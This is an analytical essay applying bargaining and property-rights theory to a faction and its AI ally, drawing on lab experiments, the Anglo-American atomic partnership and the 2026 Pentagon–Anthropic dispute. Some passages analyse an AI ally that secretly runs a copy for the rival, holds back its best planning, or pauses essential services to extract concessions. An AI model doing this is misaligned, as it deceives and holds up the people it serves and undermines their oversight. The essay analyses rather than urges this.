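λ is the factor by which joint direction of both cafés raises the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that value he could still realise alone. The condition comes from bargaining among headquarters and the two managers. A manager's reward includes one sixth of what his effort adds when only he and headquarters work together, and half of what it adds when he works alone. Central ownership multiplies the first part by λ and removes the second, so it increases his reward for effort if λ/6 exceeds 1/6 + α/2. If he could keep 20% of the value on his own, joint direction would have to raise the value of his effort by more than 60%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership also gives headquarters more reason to invest.

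Headquarters must also be able to process what it owns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N managers and a headquarters that can handle only K of their businesses. With ten managers and α still at 20%, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five businesses, and about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. They expect AI to increase K.

The early evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a system that told each store when to mix dough, which varieties to favour and when to hand out samples. Walmart's head office decided what each store would stock. These cases fit the prediction but predate modern AI, and other forces also helped chains to grow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people keep an advantage in rare situations with little data. Much of warfare fits that description. They also expect that some decisions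 must stay local where communication is too slow.

AI in this model is a tool of headquarters with no aims of its own. In a wartime alliance, the officers' knowledge goes to whoever controls the weights that absorb it. If the faction's leadership controls them, it gains power over its own commanders, who have less to bargain with and less reason to learn. If the ally effectively controls them, it holds the officers' know-how as well as its own. The leadership also gets its larger processing capacity from the ally, so it can run everything from the centre only while the ally does the processing.

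### Compute

Weights are useless without compute, so a faction that has seized its ally's weights but has no data centre cannot obtain the 60 in the example. Its s is zero until it finds somewhere to run the weights.

Title to compute is legally the most familiar of the three, because courts have long experience with buildings and machines. A cloud operator typically owns or leases the site and the chips, a utility supplies the power, and customers hold contracts for computing time. A state can buy or requisition the site. A data centre cannot be copied, so a transfer of control deprives the previous holder of its use.

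Several parties can nevertheless shut the others out. The operator can close an account, the utility can cut the power, and soldiers can block entry to the building. The ally can own nothing in the building, but it may still have real authority over it if it runs the scheduling software that assigns chips to tasks, as it well might after a war in which speed mattered.

These powers differ in how selectively they can be used. Hart and Moore draw a similar distinction between an employer, who can dismiss one worker, and a customer, who can only drop the whole business. A faction that holds the administrator accounts can stop the ally's own projects and leave air defence running. A faction whose only real power is to cut the cable would lose air defence too if it did so. Its ally knows this, so the right to switch the machines off may be worth very little to an owner who cannot switch off one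 service at a time.

Compute is also worth the most on its own, since standard chips run any model. A cloud operator can be replaced only while other operators have spare capacity. Bombing or a blockade of chip imports could leave only one data centre working, and its operator would then be as hard to avoid as the ally.

### Data

Nobody legally owns a fact. American copyright may protect the way an author selects and arranges facts, but not the facts themselves, such as the number of fuel trucks at a depot. States protect such information with secrecy laws and physical security, and companies use confidentiality contracts. Whoever runs the sensors, storage and access permissions effectively controls the data.

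Data can be copied as easily as weights, but much of it loses value quickly. Last week's radar picture is useful mainly for history and training. The faction therefore keeps strong leverage over its ally as long as it runs the sources, such as radar stations. It cannot take back data it has already shared. If engineers have trained the weights on intercepted messages, closing the archive does not remove what the model learned from them. The faction would have to return to an older version and lose whatever else the model had learned since. Old records are worth little without someone who can interpret them, except to an enemy, who could learn the faction's habits from them.

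An ally mostly reaches data through other people's accounts. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study who should control this access. They define a delegation right as an account holder's revocable authority to let an automated agent use privileges she already has, and no others. She remains the account holder, and the agent owns nothing. In their model, a platform that may refuse all agents can protect its security, but it can also hold up users and agent makers who have already adapted to it. An unconditional right to delegate protects users from hold-up, but the agent's maker then ignores some of the risk to third parties. Zhang and Xu prefer to protect an agent from refusal only if it meets tests for security and record-keeping. Their simulations illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate any real dispute.

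Suppose a treasury official authorises the ally to make payments through the central bank. On paper she can withdraw this authority, so it gives the ally no bargaining power. In practice the ally's bargaining power depends on whether the treasury could still pay its soldiers the day after she closed the account. Certification would protect the ally from a bank that refused all automated payments, though someone independent of both sides would have to run the tests.

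Access can nonetheless give an ordinary worker power. Rajan and Zingales (1998) argue in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* that letting people work with a critical resource can motivate them better than giving them ownership. An owner has power whether or not he invests, and may avoid specialising too far, while someone with access gains power only by becoming good at using the resource. Access has this effect only if the worker can later withhold the new skill. If the faction gives its ally the railway records but holds the weights trained on them, the faction can keep most of the skill that access was supposed to reward. The ally would then gain power only to the extent that it can withhold its best work, or that the faction cannot run the updated weights without the ally.

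The table assumes that a faction rents a model from a developer and runs it in a cloud operator's data centre.

| Asset | Usual legal title | Effective control | Can it be copied? | Who can shut out whom | Value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | The developer's, through secrecy and contract more than copyright | Whoever has the files and any key | Yes, almost free | The developer can exclude users until a second copy exists | None without compute |
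| Weights trained on the faction's data | Set by contract, usually in the developer's favour | Whoever has the updated files, plus the original if the update is an add-on | Yes, almost free | The holders of an add-on and of the original can block each other | None without compute |
| Compute | The cloud operator's | Whoever holds the site, the power supply and the administrator accounts | No | The operator can exclude everyone, and so may an ally that runs the scheduling | High, since other models can use it |
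| Data | None in bare facts; secrecy laws and contracts protect the records | Whoever runs the sensors and storage | Yes, though live data soon goes stale | The faction can withhold new data but cannot recall what the weights have absorbed | Low without analysis, except to an enemy |

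## How victory changes bargaining power

What each side controls determines what it would have left if talks failed. During the war, the rival also affects the talks because it would like to hire the AI ally. Victory strengthens the faction's position by removing this other bidder and ending the emergency that made the faction need help. But by then the faction may be unable to supply its garrisons or pay its soldiers without the ally, which strengthens the ally's position.

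### An offer the ally would refuse

Suppose the faction cannot win without the ally. Victory is worth 300 to the faction and defeat 0, and the rival offers the ally 100 to change sides. If we assume for now that both partners will keep their promises, they have 300 to divide.

In Grossman and Hart's model, each side gets its fallback plus half of what the two gain by agreeing. If the ally's fallback is the rival's bid of 100 and agreement raises the total to 300, the gain is 200, so the ally gets 100 + 100 = 200 and the faction gets the other 100. But the rival's bid may only be an outside option, which the ally can take only by ending its relationship with the faction. An outside option raises the ally's share only if it exceeds what the ally would get anyway. An equal split gives the ally 150, so a bid of 100 has no effect. If the rival bid 180, the faction would have to pay the ally 180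 if the bid were an outside option, and 240 if it were a fallback.

The logic is easiest to follow when the two sides take turns making offers, as in a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Say that every refusal delays the deal and makes it worth 1% less. The faction offers first and proposes to keep x. The ally can accept 300 − x, or it can refuse and propose to keep x for itself in the next round, which is worth 0.99x today. The faction offers just enough to make the two equal:

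300 − x = 0.99x

This gives the faction about 151 and the ally about 149. The ally can threaten to leave for the rival's 100, but the faction has no reason to believe it, since the ally gains more by refusing and making a counter-offer than by leaving.

The result changes if the rival pays the ally every month during the talks. Waiting then hurts the ally less than it hurts the faction, so the ally can hold out for more. If the payments would total 100 if the talks never ended, and the delays between offers are short, the ally gets close to 200.

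In a war, the rival's bid is usually an outside option, because an ally that changed sides would take the faction's codes and plans with it, and the faction would be unlikely to keep negotiating. Unlike a human defector, an AI could avoid this by having one copy work for the rival while another bargained with the faction. As long as the faction did not find out, the rival's pay would be a fallback and the ally would get 50 more.

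The same rule applies to the faction's alternatives. A weaker model that could hold the front during the talks would raise the faction's share, but one that the faction could install only after dismissing its ally would help only if it was worth more than 150. The equal split is also an assumption. An AI that bargained better than the faction's officials and won three-quarters of any gain would get 250 with the rival's bid as a fallback and 225 with the bid as an outside option.

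### When control discourages investment

Grossman, Hart and Moore favour giving assets to the party whose investment matters most, because control improves that party's fallback and so its reward for investing. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, showed that this holds if managers can pursue other work while they negotiate. If taking the best alternative job ends the negotiation, a manager with an important investment to make should sometimes not own the assets he works with. Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, also found that losing an asset can make the loser more willing to invest. Chiu attributes the conflict with Grossman, Hart and Moore to different interpretations of the threat point (the fallback) and the outside option.

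An invented example shows why. Running the ports together is worth 100 to the faction and its ally, or 180 if the ally writes scheduling software. If the ally controls the data centre, it could leave and run a neighbouring state's ports instead, for 90 without the software and 110 with it. If the faction controls the data centre, the ally has no alternative. The faction gets nothing from the ports on its own.

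When the neighbour's business counts as a fallback, an ally in control gets 95 without the software (90 plus half of the remaining 10) and 145 with it (110 plus half of the remaining 70), a gain of 50. An ally without control gets 50 without the software (half of 100) and 90 with it (half of 180), a gain of 40. Control therefore gives the ally more reason to invest in the software, as Grossman, Hart and Moore would expect.

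When the neighbour's business is only an outside option, an ally that controls the data centre gets exactly 90 without the software and 110 with it. Both figures exceed an equal split, so the faction has to match them but need not pay more. The software therefore earns the ally 20, compared with 40 if it has no control. If writing the software costs 30, the ally does it only when the faction holds the data centre. The ability to leave makes the ally richer overall, but when it has control, most of what the software adds inside the alliance goes to the faction.

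This would be an odd general rule, because it suggests that owning things usually discourages people from improving them. *Spillovers, investment incentives and the property rights theory of the firm* (De Meza and Lockwood, 2004) shows a way to avoid it. When two parties separate, the owner of the asset often keeps part of what the other put into it. Suppose the faction holds the data centre and could earn 60 by running the ports without the ally, or 130 once the software exists. Both figures exceed an equal split, so the faction can insist on them, leaving the ally 40 or 50. The software now earns an ally without control only 10.

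| How the alternatives count | Ally's gain from the software if it controls the data centre | Ally's gain if the faction does |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 145 − 95 = 50 | 90 − 50 = 40 |
| Outside option | 110 − 90 = 20 | 90 − 50 = 40 |
| Outside option, and the faction keeps the software after a break | 110 − 90 = 20 | 50 − 40 = 10 |

An AI ally probably belongs in the last row, because engineers can train its improvements into weights that the faction holds. In that case, control encourages the ally to invest no matter how the alternatives count. If the faction cannot use the weights without the ally's cooperation, the middle row applies and the advice reverses.

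### After the rival has gone

The wartime figure of 150 rests on the assumption that promises hold. If nobody can enforce them, the two sides bargain again after the victory. The rival's offer no longer exists, so the ally's fallback is 0. The faction already has its victory, worth 300, and working together in peacetime would add 60.

If the faction can keep its victory without the ally, the two sides divide only the 60 that agreement adds, and the ally gets 30. Suppose instead that the ally runs the payroll and the garrisons' supplies, and that the faction would lose 150 of its 300 if the two sides broke with each other. Agreement now saves 150 and adds 60, so they divide 210. The ally gets 105 and the faction ends up with 255.

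The ally may also have something to lose. It might have received computing time during the war that the faction can cut off. Let L be what a break would cost the faction and M what it would cost the ally. On top of what it already holds, the ally gains

½ (60 + L − M)

With L at 0 and M at 100, this is −20, so the ally would give back part of its wartime payment to keep the rest. With L at 150 and M at 100, the ally gains 55. Victory can therefore weaken either side's bargaining position, depending on who controls the assets needed in peacetime. A faction whose own clerks can do the payroll has little to fear from a quarrel with its ally, but one that can pay its soldiers only through the ally's software may have to concede a great deal within weeks of winning.

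The payoffs expected after victory also affect choices during the war. An ally that expects 30 after the victory should take the rival's 100 now, although the alliance is worth 300. To keep the ally, the faction could pay it 70 in advance, in chips or computing time. The faction could also let itself become dependent enough that the ally would get at least 100 in the later talks, which requires L to be at least 140 if M is 0. Some of the dependence that a faction regrets after the war may therefore have made its promise believable during the war. Both methods are risky because an ally that has already received its 70 can still change sides, and nothing stops the faction's dependence from growing past 140.

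The rival could renegotiate its promise of 100 after winning, just as the faction could renegotiate its own. If neither side can commit to its promise, the ally should compare how much each would need its help after winning. That gives the ally a reason to join whichever side is less able to govern alone.

The faction's possible loss of 150 improves the ally's bargaining position only if the ally can stop work without ending the relationship. If the ally keeps the payroll running on the wartime terms during talks, the faction loses nothing by delaying. The ally could threaten to leave for good, but the faction can ignore that threat because the ally has no rival to go to. A threat to pause for a day or two is more credible because the ally would lose little and the faction a lot. The faction can reduce this danger if it can respond by cutting the ally's computing time, so that both sides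 lose from a pause.

L also changes over time. If the faction trains enough clerks and engineers to reduce L by 30 a year, the ally's share falls from 105 by 15 a year and reaches 30 after five years. The ally would therefore want to settle at once, while the faction would want to wait, which it could not do during the war. L would rise instead if the ally took over another ministry's work each year.

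### Allies who must divide a prize

In these calculations, the two sides always agree and argue only about shares. People in laboratory experiments often fail to agree even when agreement would earn them more. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) studied what allies do just after winning in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*. The figures below come from their January 2013 working paper.

In the experiment, 282 students in Munich competed in groups of three for a prize of 450 tokens, worth 10 euros. In each group, two players were allies and the third fought alone. Each player chose how many tokens to spend, up to 250, and lost them whatever the outcome. A side's chance of winning was its share of all the tokens spent. A lone winner kept the whole prize. If the allies won, each chose whether to split the prize or fight the other for all of it in a second contest of the same kind. If only one chose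 to fight, the fight still took place nine times out of ten.

Players who want only money do better by splitting the prize than by fighting over it. If two such players fought, each would spend 112.5 tokens on the second contest for an even chance at 450, an expected gain of 112.5. An equal split gives each player 225, and even the smaller share of a 70–30 split is 135. Yet 24.0% of winning alliances fought when the rule was an equal split, and 54.5% fought when it was 70–30. The fighters spent about 165 tokens each, which left them with about 60 on average.

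Players with the smaller part were about 31 percentage points more likely to choose a fight than those with the larger part. A random draw after the victory decided who got which part, so during the war each ally's expected share was the same as under an equal split. Yet each ally spent about 17 tokens less on the joint war than the estimated 54 under an equal split. They seem to have valued victory less because they expected a fight afterward.

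Players were also more likely to reject the split the more they had spent on the war relative to their partners, and unequal contributions led to more expensive fights. A faction that lost people in the fighting may well think it contributed more than an ally that supplied computing time, however much the ally's plans affected the outcome.

In two other versions, the allies made non-binding declarations before the war about whether they meant to split the prize or fight over it. About 89% promised to split when the other players could see the declaration, and about 81% when only the experimenters could. The share of victories that ended in a fight hardly changed, at 25.4% and 27.5%. Private declarations also predicted behaviour better than public ones. An ally's public assurance that it will accept its agreed share should therefore be treated as weak evidence. What the system writes when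 it believes nobody will read it might be more informative, if the faction could be sure the system believed that.

*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) reports an experiment in which the winning allies had to fight each other for the prize. They fought harder than strangers did over the same prize, and alliances that expected such a fight put less effort into the war. *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (Max Planck Society, 2012) reports that two allies together spent only half as much as their lone enemy even when they knew they would share the prize peacefully, and less still when they expected to fight over it.

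The finding about wartime effort is less secure than it sounds. In a 2010 working paper with the same title, based on 240 students, Ke and colleagues found no such drop, although theory predicted that the allies' joint effort would fall from 50 tokens to 18. They also found no significant difference between former allies and strangers. About 48% of players who expected a later fight admitted trying to save effort at their partner's expense, compared with about 32% of those who would share equally. The drop of 17 tokens in the 2015 study supports the published version, but the same three researchers conducted all of this work.

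The players in the experiments were equally strong, had a few euros at stake, and did not depend on one another's skills. A faction that faces destruction is unlikely to hold back because it dreads the peace talks. The ally might hold back, for example by saving its best planning for later, since defeat may be no worse for it than victory on bad terms.

### Britain, the United States and the bomb

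The British-American partnership that built the atomic bomb is a useful historical test because the partners' assets and agreements are well documented. Britain contributed early knowledge and the United States contributed factories. They fell out over the terms when the war ended.

Britain was ahead in atomic bomb research in 1941. Two physicists at Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had calculated in March 1940 that a sphere of 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and British reports helped convince the Americans that the project was practical. When President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort in October 1941, the British responded coolly. Within a year the American programme had overtaken theirs. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and urged him to trade it for a merger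 while the Americans still wanted it.

By January 1943 the Americans had cut off most of the exchange of atomic information with Britain. They had already learned most of what Britain could teach them, and Britain could not afford to build a full-scale plant of its own during the war.

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 reflected this weakness. The two governments agreed to pool their work and never to use the bomb against each other. They also agreed not to use it against anyone else, or share information with third parties, without each other's consent. To get Britain back into the wartime project, Churchill gave up a peacetime right by letting the American president decide what commercial use Britain could make of atomic energy after the war. British scientists then joined the Americans at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and at other sites.

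In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. Under it, full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. The memorandum did not define full collaboration, and no court could have enforced it. Roosevelt died the following April, and his officials could not find the American copy, which somebody had put among a naval aide's papers. Churchill lost office in July.

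Roosevelt and Churchill's successors, Truman and Attlee, promised "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. When Britain asked for help designing its plants, Truman replied in April 1946 that the promise did not extend that far. In August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned sharing secret atomic data with any foreign country.

Uranium gave Britain its strongest remaining leverage over the United States. Most of the ore came from the Belgian Congo, and British investors owned a large block of shares in the mining company. A joint body bought the ore for both governments, and from 1946 the two countries divided it equally. Britain accumulated ore it could not yet use, while American plants needed more. In 1947 senior members of Congress learned that Britain could veto American use of the bomb, and some wanted to make aid to Britain conditional on ending the veto.

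The two governments agreed to a modus vivendi in January 1948. Britain gave up its veto and let the United States have all the Congo ore for two years. The president gave up his power over British commercial use, and the Americans promised information in nine technical areas. The Americans then interpreted those areas narrowly, and the British got less than they had hoped for.

Britain had decided a year earlier to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the bomb off Western Australia in October 1952. The British hoped that success would restore the partnership, but four weeks later the United States tested its first hydrogen device, and Britain was years behind again.

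The partnership revived after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Later that month President Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change the law. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design in November. Congress then allowed the United States to share weapon designs with allies that had made substantial progress of their own, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958.

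| Date | What the United States could withhold | What Britain could withhold | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Money and industrial capacity | A lead in bomb research | Britain put off a joint project |
| 1943 | Plants, materials and new results | Its scientists, but little new knowledge | Britain regained access and conceded its commercial rights |
| 1944 | The same, on a much larger scale | Scientists at American sites, help in buying uranium | A vague promise of collaboration after the war |
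| 1946 | Plant designs, bomb material and production experience | Half of the Congo ore, consent to use of the bomb | American law ended most sharing |
| 1948 | Technical information and economic aid | The same ore, a growing stockpile, consent | Each side gave up some rights |
| 1952 | Hydrogen bomb research and large stocks of material | Air bases for American bombers, but little atomic knowledge | American law stayed largely as it was |
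| 1958 | Tested weapon designs and nuclear materials | Its own hydrogen bomb work, scientists and plutonium | Close exchange resumed |

Hold-up fits the events of 1948 best. Each government controlled something the other had come to depend on, and used it to get concessions that the wartime agreement had not provided for. The fit is still imperfect, because American economic aid had nothing to do with either side's investment in the bomb. The 1943 agreement fits only partly. Britain had shared its research before settling the terms, and it then accepted worse ones. But the Americans gained most of their advantage by building faster, and they did not need to exploit anything Britain had sunk into the partnership.

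The 1946 Act is a poor example of hold-up, although it did Britain the most damage. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement or the Hyde Park memorandum, which the White House had kept secret. They wanted civilian control of atomic energy and feared leaks, especially after the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included the British physicist Alan Nunn May. A hold-up also requires a demand, and the United States demanded nothing in return for resuming the exchange. Truman's refusal in April comes closer to hold-up, because his government knew of the promises. It resembles the case in which the faction can keep its victory without the ally and so offers the ally little.

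The next talks on closer cooperation also failed because of espionage. They collapsed after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, confessed in early 1950 to having spied for the Soviet Union.

Nuclear cooperation between Britain and the United States revived in 1958, after Britain's fallback had become much better and the Soviet Union had become a more frightening common rival. The effects of these two changes are difficult to separate. Eisenhower promised cooperation after Sputnik and two weeks before Britain's successful test in November 1957, which supports the Soviet explanation, but Britain had already tested weapons that summer and presented them as hydrogen bombs. Cooperation did not revive in 1952, when Britain could already build a bomb alone, which also suggests that a better fallback was not enough by itself. The Americans would have gained little from working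 with Britain then.

Victory was not the main turning point in Britain's bargaining power, which had already declined by 1943. Britain's chief asset was knowledge, and the Americans kept what they had learned whether or not the partnership continued. Its claim on the Congo ore held its value for much longer because the Americans could not copy uranium. An AI ally whose contribution ends up in weights that the faction holds is in a weak position, as Britain was in 1943. If the ally effectively controls the only working data centre, it still has something to bargain with, as Britain did with its ore claim in 1947.

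Britain could also start again without its partner. Its scientists went home remembering much of the Los Alamos design, and it had its own territory, budget and factories. An AI ally that loses access to compute has no such resources with which to start again.

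## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic

While Britain and the United States bargained over knowledge and ore, the Pentagon and Anthropic bargained in 2025 and 2026 over an AI model already used in military operations. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses. When they failed to agree, the government tried to shut the company out of defence work, and two federal courts reached opposite results under different statutes. The dispute is probably the closest real case to a quarrel between a faction and its AI ally, although Anthropic is a developer rather than the AI itself and the Pentagon had not just won a war.

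### The demand for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the court ruling reprinted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon was by then using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision.

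That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to put similar wording in all its AI service contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

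Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon's wording, which allowed "all lawful uses" of a model, would have given the Pentagon something very close to residual control rights over it. For example, if no statute forbids an agency from having Claude combine commercial records into a profile of every resident of a city, the Pentagon's wording would let the agency decide whether to do so, while Anthropic's policy would rule it out.

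Anthropic's policy also left most residual rights with the Pentagon, since it permitted whatever it did not forbid. The company wanted to keep two specific rights, but the limits of such rights can be unclear, and somebody has to interpret them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin traced the complaint to one unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor. She found no sign that the company had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

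Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. He described this as an approval role in military decisions. Lin found no evidence that the company sought any say beyond its usage policy. Still, Michael's worry is reasonable in hold-up terms, because a commander who must call a supplier for permission while missiles are in the air has no time to find another, so the supplier could ask for almost anything in return. Lin describes no case in which Anthropic asked for something in return for an exception.

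### Threats and fallbacks

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to meet defence needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

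Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Both allowed up to six months for the change, during which Anthropic was to keep supplying the Pentagon. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help.

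Both sides had made substantial sunk investments in the relationship. Anthropic had completed 18 months of vetting for a top-secret clearance, obtained approvals for sensitive government cloud work and provided dedicated models for government customers. The Pentagon had built Claude into its classified systems and had no other model there. Hegseth's many other vendors were a weak fallback in February because none could take over immediately. The six-month transition let the Pentagon keep using Claude while it improved that fallback.

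Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. A company planning a hold-up would make switching harder. Anthropic was also defending restrictions already in force, while the Pentagon asked for new terms after Anthropic had invested, so the Pentagon looks more like the party attempting a hold-up. But GenAI.mil was a new deployment, and a customer may fairly ask for different terms on a new deal.

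Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best case for the Pentagon. He argues for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, that a mission-critical AI vendor creates operational uncertainty if it "reserves control over lawful military uses". This concern is about future hold-up, so it does not depend on Anthropic having already done anything wrong, and it grows as the military relies more on one model. It is a strong argument for refusing to buy Claude, but a weaker one for punishing the company.

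The threat to punish the company changed the bargaining more than the threat to stop buying. The formula for bargaining after victory illustrates the difference with invented figures. Suppose a new contract would add 60, and that in a break the Pentagon would lose 40 and Anthropic 20. Anthropic then gains ½(60 + 40 − 20) = 40. If penalties raise its loss from a break to 220, it gets ½(60 + 40 − 220) = −60. A company that cared only about money would accept terms that left it 60 worse off than before rather than lose 220.

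Anthropic refused even though it estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. It may have valued the two restrictions more than the lost revenue, or expected a court to remove the penalties. Amodei's statements support the first explanation, and the lawsuits Anthropic filed on 9 March are consistent with both.

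Only part of this pressure was hold-up. A customer that threatens to stop buying puts at risk the money its supplier has sunk in serving it. Hegseth also threatened Anthropic's business with everyone else who worked for the military, which no ordinary customer could do. Lin made a similar constitutional distinction, holding that ending a contract would have been an exercise of contractual power, while barring the company from all federal work and penalising its private partners was an exercise of sovereign power.

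The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court decided whether the act could force a company to drop limits on use. Lin thought the threat undermined the government's case, because it treated Anthropic as essential to national security days before Hegseth called it a danger. The two positions make more sense as bargaining threats, since carrying out either would have hurt the company. Using the act would also have left the government with the problem General Motors had with the Fisher brothers. It might have obtained the current model by order, but it would have had trouble ordering engineers to do their best work on the next one.

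### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. The first, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, secretly add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to any person rather than to an adversary. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, the one under the 2010 law before Lin in San Francisco and the one under the 2018 law before the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

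Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend those before it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

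On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it notice and a hearing. She wrote that the 2010 law covered covert tampering, not an open refusal of contract terms. Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote the Pentagon's four-page memo justifying the designation, although regulations assigned the risk assessment to the department's intelligence chief. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which Lin thought no one would write to a company he believed to be a saboteur.

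The government won on some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no part. She also left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. Before her ruling, the Justice Department had retreated from Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the department conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

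On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 act. Katsas and Rao had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the definition of such a risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. Their ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar the company from the rest of the government.

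Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

| Issue | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The 2010 law, aimed at adversaries | The 2018 act, with no bad motive required |
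| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Notice | None before the penalties | Prompt, with a fair chance to contest |
| Power over a deployed model | None | The government had dropped this claim |
| Influence through training and new versions | The Pentagon could test and refuse new versions | Enough to support a finding of risk |
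| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The difference in statutes explains only part of this. The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin relied on the insults in Hegseth's and Trump's announcements and on the late email to Amodei, while Katsas and Rao gave more weight to the contract term that Anthropic would not sign. Both readings have some support. The Pentagon demanded access to Claude for all lawful uses months before the public quarrel, so Hegseth did not invent the demand as a punishment, but the ban on all business with Anthropic went far beyond what was needed to replace Claude.

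Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, also warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broad legal questions (Foretek, 2026, for Law360).

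On 20 November, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. He relies on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling stands until the court acts. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), from a law firm that advises contractors, points out that the government needed to win only once to put companies that use Claude in defence work at legal risk.

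### Could Anthropic still change Claude?

In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. If that had been true, the company would have had effective control of a weapon system's software, whatever its contract allowed.

The evidence before Lin contradicted the government's claim. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users type into it. The model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before they allow it into use. The usage policy was only a written promise, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. This evidence came from the company's own executives, so a sceptic might discount it, but the government offered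 nothing to rebut it and eventually gave up the claim.

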